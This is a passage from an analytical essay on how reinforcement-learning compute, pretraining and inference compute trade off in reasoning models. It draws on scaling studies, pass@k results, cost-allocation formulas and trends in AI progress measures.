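Researchers have compared pretraining with inference more fully than they have compared RL with inference. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the best way to use extra inference compute depended on the difficulty of the question. Choosing the method by difficulty made inference more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and picking the best. With the same total FLOP, a small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

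Snell and colleagues took the pretrained models as given. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers should pretrain a model they know will make many attempts at each question. Its experiments varied model size, pretraining tokens and the number of attempts, and used no RL. The 106 checkpoints ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters.

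The usual rule for pretraining, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. Roberts and colleagues set two budgets:

training: 6·N·D, and inference: 2·N·k

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, and k the number of attempts. A smaller model can afford both more pretraining tokens and more attempts.

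One comparison used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per output token for inference. With these budgets, a model with 37 million parameters can train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts at each question. A model with 455 million parameters can train on about 9.4 billion tokens, close to what the Chinchilla rule recommends, and make only two attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model solved 49.9% of the questions in at least one attempt, and the larger one solved 27.3%. Small models with long pretraining scored higher on all eight tasks, though on some both scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07%.

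The advantage remained after Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example answers, although the best amount of pretraining was somewhat lower. They didn't test whether it remains after RL. Their scores are also pass@k, which assumes a perfect method of choosing among the answers. With an imperfect method, 27 attempts would be worth less, and the best model would probably be larger.

One of their two formulas for the model's error also shows why an exchange rate between pretraining and inference need not be constant:

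L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other three terms are the errors due to limited size, limited data and too few attempts. (A and B have different meanings here from those in the S-shaped law.) If the model's size is fixed, the exponent for trading pretraining tokens against attempts is

r = (β × error from limited data) / (γ × error from too few attempts)

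As D grows, the error from limited data shrinks and r falls, while more attempts raise r. The equal-performance curve therefore bends on logarithmic axes, even though the formula has no interaction between data and attempts. A fixed exponent, such as 1.4 for pretraining against inference, can only be an average over part of the curve.

### The missing measurement for RL and inference

A search for a 2026 paper that plots equal-performance curves for RL against inference compute found none. The tests by Hou and colleagues come closest, but they would need compute on both axes. An experiment that supplied the curves could work like this:

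1. Train one base model with one RL recipe, and save checkpoints at 1x, 3x, 10x, 30x and 100x some starting amount of RL compute. Record the FLOP for generation, updates and grading separately.
2. During training, interrupt the reasoning at random points and have the model answer immediately. Khatri and colleagues already did this between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Interruptions between 1,000 and 100,000 would teach the model to make good use of any limit.
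3. Test every checkpoint at the same set of limits, on problems that it hasn't seen, and record how many tokens it actually uses.
4. For each score, find the number of tokens that each checkpoint needs to reach it, and plot that number against RL compute with both axes logarithmic. The downward slope is r.

One exponent is enough if the curves for different scores are straight and parallel, but their slopes will vary across the chart if the interaction in T1 is real.

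Recording the number of tokens actually used avoids the problem with OpenAI's RL graph. In *InftyThink+* (2026), for example, answers took longer and longer to generate as ordinary RL continued, while a reward for efficiency controlled their length better.

The test also needs many problems. With the 30 problems of one year's AIME, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 9 points. If 10x more inference adds 30 points, that error is equivalent to 0.3 orders of magnitude of inference. If r is 0.5, 10x more RL would replace 0.5 orders of magnitude of inference, so the error is more than half the size of the effect being measured. With 1,000 problems, the error falls to 1.6 points, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude. Some of the error cancels out in comparisons between checkpoints if they all attempt the same problems.

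The extra tests would add little compute to a long RL run. Suppose each step uses 768 attempts averaging 10,000 tokens, with the number of attempts taken from the standard recipe of Khatri and colleagues. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 1,000 steps take about 6.1 × 10^10 FLOP per parameter. Testing a checkpoint with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, up to 100,000 tokens long, takes at most 3.2 × 10^9, or about 5% as much. Testing shorter token limits adds very little, because the same reasoning can be cut off at each limit. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would take far more compute, since it requires another RL run, but it would show whether the exchange rate changes with pretraining as the chess results suggest.

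## What extra inference cannot replace

An exchange rate between RL and inference makes sense only if the model with less RL can reach the same score by using more inference. One reply to Ord's essay argued that it often can't. Every model has a maximum score it can reach with extra inference, and RL may raise that maximum above what the earlier model could ever reach.

The commenter took Grok 4 as an example and guessed that it had at least 10,000 times as much RL as some early version of the same model. At Ord's rate, 10,000 times as much RL is worth 100 times as much inference, so the early version should match Grok 4 if it runs for 100 times as long. The commenter clearly doubted that it would.

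### A ceiling on inference

A ceiling changes r long before inference stops helping. Suppose the score rises with inference as

P = A·I / (I + h)

where A is the ceiling and h is the amount of inference that gets the model halfway to it. Suppose also that 10x more RL raises A from 50% to 70% and leaves h alone. To reach a score of P, the earlier model then needs (70 − P)/(50 − P) times as much inference as the later one.

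| Score to reach | Extra inference the earlier model needs | r |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2x | 0.30 |
| 40% | 3x | 0.48 |
| 45% | 5x | 0.70 |
| 49% | 21x | 1.32 |
| 50% or more | no amount is enough | none |

Someone who measured r at a score of 40% would get about 0.5, with no sign that at a score of 50%, inference can't replace RL at all. So Ord's rate and the commenter's doubt could both be right. The tests by Hou and colleagues support the idea of a ceiling, since longer reasoning hardly helped their model before RL.

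Ord replied that a model reaches these higher scores only by writing out the longer reasoning that RL makes useful, so whoever pays for the RL must also pay for more inference each time the model is used. Epoch AI takes a similar view. It accepts that RL lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before "with any amount of test-time compute", such as many of the long tasks METR uses to evaluate AI systems. But these tasks often need more steps, and more RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into each token. RL and inference are complements for such tasks because the model needs both. The objection therefore limits where r applies but doesn't refute Ord's point about cost.

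### Repeated attempts

The gains from longer reasoning can level off, but the chance of at least one success keeps rising with the number of independent attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test.

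By this measure, a model can solve any problem on which its chance of success is above zero. As Yue, Chen and colleagues point out in a study discussed below, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. The limit on repeated attempts is therefore practical, set by how many attempts the available compute allows.

Long problems reach that point quickly. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. When the models added up a list of numbers, the chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, each extra 26 numbers divided the chance by about 2.7. If the chance starts near 100% and keeps falling at this rate, the model succeeds about 2.3% of the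 time with 100 numbers and 0.05% of the time with 200. It would need about 4,500 attempts at the longer list to be as likely to get a correct sum as it is in 100 attempts at the shorter one.

On the same assumptions, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, would add 200 numbers correctly in 58% of attempts. That improvement came from model size, not RL. But if RL similarly made each step more reliable, the number of attempts it replaced would grow exponentially with task length, so no single r could describe both short and long tasks.

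### Recognising the right answer

A problem counts toward the 87% if any of its 100 attempts is right. The user still has to find a right attempt, and on average only 2 of the 100 are right.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It gives the user the full benefit of the 100 attempts by rejecting the wrong ones, but only if the model can write formal proofs and the formal statement matches the intended question. For programming, unit tests run the code on prepared examples and check its output. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. When o1-ioi passed the gold-medal threshold with 10,000 submissions per problem, the contest's own tests selected the successful submissions.

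A majority vote would probably fail here. Two right answers out of 100 can win only if no wrong answer appears more than once or twice. In the chips problem from the first section, a common wrong answer such as 1024 would easily get more votes than the correct 902. More attempts make this worse, because the most common answer then wins more reliably.

A learned judge, which is a model trained to assess answers, falls in between. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. From 100 attempts, the judge will accept 1.8 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones on average, so only 27% of accepted answers are right. Making 1,000 attempts multiplies both numbers by ten, so the percentage stays the same. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the judge could accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers. If the model solved the problem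 in 0.05% of attempts, the judge could accept only about one in 40,000.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives the accuracy of such feedback as one reason there is no universal scaling law for inference yet. A user with a proof checker might match the gain from an RL run with a handful of extra attempts, while a user who has to rely on a vote among the attempts might not match it with any number.

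### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six math benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images.

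The RL-trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained counterpart with 128 attempts. On problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, 450 steps of RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt but lowered it from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. Most of the one-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, while the 256-attempt score fell mostly after that.

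The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model hadn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved on a school arithmetic test, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, improved the results however many attempts the model was given.

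A later study, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct comparison of RL with repeated attempts. (RLVR is RL with automatically checked answers.) The study tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every doubling from 1 to 256 attempts. The table uses its results for a GRPO-trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column interpolates between the doublings.

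| Score | Attempts needed after RL | Attempts needed before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5% | 1 | 2.3 |
| 84.6% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 88.3% | 16 | 8 |
| 91.0% | 64 | 17 |
| 93.0% | 256 | 39 |

With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, one attempt after RL was worth only 2.3 attempts before it. Beyond about five attempts, the model from before RL needed fewer attempts to reach the same success rate. So for a user with a perfect checker and plenty of compute, the RL made the model worse. We can't calculate r from this result because the model had no RL of this kind beforehand.

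Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@256 to the choice of training problems. If a model solves a training problem in at least one of eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions, which can make it less likely to solve other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. A better choice of problems might therefore avoid much of the loss.

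These experiments were also small. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a trained model overtake its base model at large k. Leading companies use far more RL compute and more varied tasks, so the decline at large k may not occur in their models.

### Solutions that RL brings within reach

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RL, although even more solvable problems became unsolvable. They then gave most of the weight in training to problems with no success in eight attempts. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, but this method gave every wrong attempt a fixed penalty, which pushed the model towards answers it hadn't tried. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to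 63.3% after this training.

The exam has 30 problems, so that is an increase from 16 to 19. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that RL doesn't have to reduce pass@256, but weaker evidence that RL creates solutions the base model could never have found.

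In their chess study, Shen and colleagues could look at the probability the model assigned to every move. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But RL strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

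If a model makes a move with 4% probability before RL, it can already find that move, since 16 attempts would include it about half the time. RL makes a bigger difference when a puzzle requires several such moves in a row. If each of three moves has a 4% chance, the full solution appears once in about 16,000 attempts. If RL raises each chance to 40%, the full solution appears about once in 16. RL can therefore bring a solution within practical reach even though the model could already produce every step. People who disagree about whether RL creates abilities on long tasks or only amplifies them are partly disagreeing about how rare a solution must be before it counts as new.

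If RL makes only eight attempts at a problem, it can't learn directly from a solution that appears once in 16,000 attempts. It has to learn from easier problems that use the same steps, and experiments have given conflicting results about when this works. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Even when a model could perform every operation reliably, RL failed to teach it the combination if no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible, and RL then brought large gains.

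*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern for chains of algebra problems. After a model had seen examples of two-part chains, RL taught it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without the examples, RL did not help, although the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL strengthened individual mathematical skills, but scores stayed near zero in most cases where a problem required a new kind of solution.

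So RL seems to extend a model's reach when it has some initial success to build on. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also describes the edge of a model's competence as where RL may bring out new behaviour. This gives RL an advantage over repeated attempts, because RL on three-part chains may improve every later attempt at a five-part chain, while a hundred attempts at the five-part chain don't improve the next hundred.

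### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when prompted to reason at length. When the irrelevant material was Python code instead, its accuracy dropped to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

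In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

The study's largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five irrelevant statements, came from a different comparison. Gema and colleagues did not set how long the model reasoned, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) discusses another explanation, that a model writes a long answer because it started with a wrong approach and has trouble correcting it. When the prompt set the amount of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on these questions stayed about the same. Gema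 and colleagues also found no such declines on standard arithmetic tests.

Newer studies still find that extra reasoning can hurt, including on ordinary tests. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), it starts to hurt at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each reasoning step and made them answer. Most were open models that work with images. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, one of these models scored 70.5% without reasoning and 73.0% with its full reasoning. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped the first time it had the right answer.

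Nobody could achieve that 84.9% in practice, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. The measure also gives the model a new chance to be right after every step, much as pass@k does with separate attempts. Lucky guesses probably aren't the main cause, though, since models lost a correct answer on 24% of open-ended questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. Caldarella and colleagues found the same problem in two open models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text-only tests that included the 2025 AIME.

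*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) measured average losses of 5.6 to 13.4 accuracy points across six models, compared with stopping at the best moment. It picked that moment with hindsight, separately for each chain of thought, so the losses are an upper limit on what a practical stopping rule could recover. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. There is therefore strong evidence that some 2026 models still reason past correct answers, but we know less about how much accuracy they lose by doing so in normal use. We also can't infer from the results for Qwen3 and InternS1 whether the strongest commercial models have the same problem.

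Where longer reasoning lowers the score, b and r are both negative. A user who knows where the score peaks can limit reasoning to that length, but the model can't score higher than that peak by reasoning longer. To go higher, the user has to use inference differently, for example by making several attempts, or choose a better-trained model. RL can help by teaching a model when to stop. Shorter limits alone may not be enough. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, common methods of stopping early removed up to half of the unnecessary reasoning but didn't prevent the loss of correct answers.

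### When a finite exchange rate exists

For two models that differ only in RL, a finite and positive r exists at a given score under four conditions:

1. The model with less RL can reach the score within an affordable budget. Qu gives the name "amplification" to cases where complete solutions already appear often enough to find, but notes that these range from one success in five attempts to one in 100,000.
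2. Extra inference still raises the score at that point. Once longer reasoning has reached its peak, no further amount of it can replace RL.
3. The user can pick out right answers as well as the test assumes. A rate based on pass@k doesn't apply to someone who has to rely on a vote.
4. RL raises the score under the same method of inference. On MATH-500, it did so with one attempt but not with 256.

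o1's results on AIME meet the second and fourth conditions, since both lines in OpenAI's graphs rise all the way. The graphs don't establish the first condition, because the inference graph presumably shows only the finished model, so no one outside OpenAI knows how high a checkpoint from early in the RL run would have scored with 100x more inference. An r of 0.5 therefore reasonably describes small trades near the finished model, but it doesn't show that inference could have replaced most of o1's RL.

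Even when all four conditions hold for an average score, they can fail for individual problems. Two models might both score 60% on a test of 100 problems, one through more RL and the other through more attempts, yet each might solve ten problems that the other can't. A user who needs a solution to one of those problems can't get it by trading one kind of compute for the other at the average rate.

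## The cost of training set against the cost of use

Where inference can replace RL, a developer still has to work out which is cheaper. The developer pays for RL once but pays for inference on every question. Epoch AI notes that leading models train on tens of thousands of GPUs, whereas each running copy needs only a few dozen. If extra RL saves a tenth of a cent per question, it saves $1 over a thousand questions and $1 billion over a trillion.

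### The cheapest split

Let R be spending on RL, and I spending on inference over the model's whole life. Along an equal-performance curve, I = K·R^(−r), so the total bill is

R + K·R^(−r)

One more dollar of RL adds a dollar to the first term and takes r·I/R dollars off the second. More RL lowers the bill as long as that saving exceeds a dollar. The bill is lowest when

r·I/R = 1, so R/I = r

If r is 0.5, as estimated from OpenAI's curves, RL spending should be half of lifetime inference spending, or a third of the two combined. If r is 1.2, the rate for Hex, RL spending should be 55% of the total.

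The rule applies to money even if a FLOP costs more in one stage than in the other, because constant prices change K but not r. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, which consists largely of inference. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as one of pretraining.

Developers usually start with an existing model they want to improve. At r = 0.5, increasing RL compute tenfold adds 9R to the bill. Getting the same improvement from inference takes 10^0.5 = 3.16 times as much inference compute, which adds 2.16I. RL is therefore cheaper when 2.16I exceeds 9R, or when I is more than about 4.2R. The table compares two developers with the same inference bill, in millions of dollars.

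| Way to get the same improvement | Added cost if R = 10, I = 200 | Added cost if R = 100, I = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x more RL | 90 | 900 |
| 3.16x more inference | 432 | 432 |
| Cheapest mix of the two | 90 | 346 |

The first developer has spent too little on RL. Spending ten times more on it would bring the ratio of RL spending to inference spending (R/I) to exactly 0.5, where no other mix is cheaper. The second developer is already at 0.5 and should multiply both kinds of spending by 2.15.

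Under the log-linear formula, the best ratio of RL to inference stays at R/I = r however good the model becomes, so both should grow by the same factor. The formula doesn't support Ord's suggestion, made in an online discussion, that developers would do best to scale inference by 10,000x for every 100x of RL, which would make RL a shrinking share of the total cost.

Heavier use of a model justifies more RL, but not in proportion. If the number of questions rises by a factor of n, the best RL budget rises by a factor of n^(1/(1+r)). With r = 0.5, ten times as many questions justify 4.6 times as much RL, which lets the developer cut the inference used on each question by a little more than half.

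These totals leave out RL's tendency to lengthen answers. Suppose the first developer's tenfold increase in RL also doubles the length of its model's answers. Inference then costs 400 instead of 200, and the total rises by 290 rather than 90. Users get better answers for the extra money. The developer could limit the length, but would lose some of the benefit of the RL. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, while most of their headline gains required about 30x more inference. If training and inference had each cost 100 before, training would now cost 101 and inference 3,000.

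### Epoch AI's case for similar spending

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which predates o1, derived the same rule for training as a whole. It started from the apparent coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference used about as much compute as training one model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use.

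Epoch AI's explanation is that developers can trade a tenfold increase in training compute for a roughly tenfold cut in inference compute, and vice versa. A developer who uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could switch to 10 of each and cut the total from 101 to 20. If a tenfold increase in training compute instead allowed a hundredfold cut in inference compute, the total would be lowest with two thirds spent on training and one third on inference. Starting from 150 units of each, using 26% more training compute and 37% less inference compute would lower the total from 300 to 283. Starting from the best split, 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same change would raise the total from 300 to 315.

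Moderate errors in the exchange rate don't matter much, because one bill would be more than ten times the other only if the exponent were below 0.1 or above 10. The techniques that Epoch AI surveyed have exponents from about 0.6, for training a smaller model on more data, to 2, for repeated attempts that are easy to check. An exponent of 0.5 for RL is slightly below that range but still keeps the two bills within a factor of two.

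The argument assumes that developers can shift compute freely and know in advance how much people will use a model, and it leaves out the falling price of compute. Epoch AI thought it most likely to fail if developers ran out of ways to save on inference. A very popular model might already answer in as few tokens as it can, like a Hex player searching a single node. Its developer could then spend far more on inference than on training without having made a mistake. However, the exchange rate only has to hold near the split between training and inference that the developer has chosen.

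Epoch AI counted all training together. To separate RL from pretraining, we can add a pretraining term to the formula for the score:

P = p·log10(T) + a·log10(R) + b·log10(I) + c

where T is spending on pretraining. One more dollar adds points in proportion to p/T, a/R or b/I, depending on where it goes. At the cheapest split these are equal, so T, R and I are in the ratio p : a : b. From OpenAI's curves, a is about 15 and b about 30. Ord assumes that 100x more pretraining is worth 1,000x more inference, which makes p 45. The split would then be 50% for pretraining, 17% for RL and 33% for inference.

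These shares combine rates from different systems, so they are only illustrative. They fit Epoch AI's conclusion, with training as a whole using twice as much compute as inference. They also suggest that RL should get about a third as much compute as pretraining, far more than it got in the first reasoning models.

### Why early RL was cheap

If p is three times a, a dollar of RL adds more than a dollar of pretraining until RL spending reaches a third of pretraining spending. A dollar of RL adds about 33 times as much as a dollar of pretraining when RL spending is 1% of pretraining spending, and a third as much when the two are equal. RL can therefore be a very good investment while spending on it is relatively small, even if its slope on a logarithmic axis is shallow.

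Ord makes the point with total training costs. The table extends the calculation, with pretraining compute set at 1.

| RL compute before the increase | Total training compute before | Total after 10x more RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If a 9% increase in training costs replaced a 3x increase in inference compute, it was a very good deal for a company with as many users as OpenAI. Epoch AI similarly estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that compute for reasoning training had been growing about 10x every three to five months, compared with 4–5x a year for pretraining. At that pace, a model in the second row would reach the third within months, and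 further growth in reasoning training would then start to multiply the whole training budget.

xAI seems to have reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, judging by a chart in its launch video. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10x or 100x more RL, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

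But more RL can be worth the 5.5x increase in training costs, because the alternative is a larger inference bill. Suppose pretraining and RL have each cost 100, and inference will cost 1,000. Scaling RL tenfold adds 900, while the equivalent 3.16x increase in inference adds 2,160. A company with that much use should keep scaling RL well past the point where it costs as much as pretraining. Ord says leading developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them, but doesn't say how much more.

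Figures on RL's share in 2026 are scarce. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a digital consultancy, relays a disclosure from Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Cursor said that it had scaled up RL by 20x on the same base model for Composer 1.5, and that this RL used more compute than pretraining the base. At r = 0.5, the 20x increase would replace about 4.5x of inference. When a developer reuses a base model, the pretraining compute has already been spent, so it makes sense to compare RL with future inference. A large RL share in such a model doesn't show that a company training from scratch should choose the same share.

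Anthropic has given a ceiling on training compute instead of a share. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a later clarification that this includes RL. Ord puts the pretraining of 2025 models at about 10^25 FLOP. If RL had matched that and then grown another 100x, it would have reached 10^27 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. Most 2026 Claude models therefore didn't improve through such an increase, though the largest may have.

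### Falling prices

Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will require orders of magnitude more inference, and that users will have to pay for it each time. Epoch AI accepts that the cost can be high when a capability first appears, but doubts that it stays high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls "very roughly" 5–10x a year.

Its FrontierMath example, described in the first section, is at the low end. GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort matched o4-mini's score at high effort with 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year.

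Developers can lower the cost of use by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation, and by teaching models to reason more briefly. Better software and newer chips also make each token cheaper. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce a complex web interface perfectly, but at first only for $50,000. After two years, the price would be $500 if it fell 10x each year, or $2,000 if it fell 5x each year.

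At those rates, it would take about 18 to 25 months for answers from the first reasoning models, which used 30x as much inference, to become as cheap as the old answers. Ord has used a slower rate of efficiency gains, about 3x a year, at which it would take three years. The difference matters less to someone who always uses the newest model, because their bill won't fall if the best models use ten times as many tokens each year while prices fall tenfold.

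Epoch AI gives two reasons for caution about its estimate. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the fall may come from how researchers measure capability. Also, models below a certain size probably can't act as capable general agents, however well developers train them.

The fall in price also depends partly on RL. If GPT-5.2 had 10x more RL than o4-mini, an r of 0.5 would account for 3.2x of the 8.6x reduction in tokens. Part of the saving users see would then come from the developer replacing inference with training. The full cost of this trade includes the cost of training each new model as well as the price of its answers.

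Cheaper inference should make developers a little less willing to pay for RL in advance. If the cost of running a given model halves every year, two years of steady use cost 54% of what they would at launch prices, and the best RL budget at r = 0.5 drops to about two thirds of what it would otherwise be. Replacing models quickly has a similar effect, because each model has less time to recover its training cost.

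### What users will pay

Developers can't recover a higher cost per answer by selling more answers, because each one costs more. In discussion of his essay, Ord argued that using 100x more inference per question would require users to pay 100x more per question, unless efficiency made up the difference. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. Ord thought that in the near future most people would pay at most about $10 a day, or perhaps $30 if they came to spend as much on AI as on owning a car. A thousandfold increase in inference would cost $1,000 a day. He therefore expected inference in consumer products to increase tenfold once, and after that to grow only as fast as efficiency improved.

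One critic replied that users would gladly pay more because RL lets models finish longer, much more valuable tasks, and expected AI to remain cheaper than hiring a person. Epoch AI, crediting the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also calls the cost of human labour an important comparison.

That comparison favours the critic for professional work. Suppose a programming task takes a person 16 hours at $100 an hour, and an AI agent costs $160 per attempt and succeeds half the time. If failures are easy to spot, the agent needs two attempts on average and costs $320 instead of $1,600. The customer saves money even though each attempt costs 160 times as much as a day of consumer use. Ord granted that 100x or 1,000x increases might be plausible in areas such as coding, but remained sceptical. The case for a low limit is much stronger for everyday chat, because a better answer there rarely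 saves hundreds of dollars.

A limit on what users will pay is also a reason to spend more on RL. Suppose a service has 100 million subscribers, spends $100 per subscriber on inference each year, and has spent $100 million on RL. Increasing RL spending tenfold would add a one-time cost of $9 per subscriber. Getting the same improvement from more inference would add $216 per subscriber every year. If subscribers won't cover that, RL may be the only affordable way to improve the answers, even if the exchange rate between RL and inference compute is poor.

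### Progress since Ord's forecast

In a late-2025 essay, Ord predicted that adding compute would do less to drive AI progress once RL became expensive. In the discussion that followed, he said that overall progress would probably slow down too, but that this wasn't his main claim. A year later, there is much more evidence about overall progress than about how much compute contributes to it.

One measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which that rate falls to 50%.

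*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. There is no sign of a slowdown, but the difference between these figures is too small to establish a speed-up, since *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis could move the doubling time by almost 10%.

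The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. That acceleration came before Ord's forecast, so testing the forecast requires more recent scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The gain of 20 points in a year exceeds the earlier trend of about 14.

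Progress may have sped up more inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. It attributed most of the speedup to AI systems doing research and development.

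Benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, though not necessarily more slowly than in 2025. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be limited to areas such as mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and RL works well.

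The general slowdown that Ord expected hadn't appeared in benchmark results by late 2026. It could still come, since Ord had allowed for another jump or two from RL. Ord's main claim is harder to test, because neither METR's horizons nor Epoch AI's index distinguishes a better-trained model from one that uses more inference. METR sets token limits, but it also checks that each model had enough tokens to do its best. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it lets a newer model use more inference than an older one. At the rates from OpenAI's curves, a 15-point rise in scores over a year could come from 10x more RL, or from 3.2x more inference with no additional RL.

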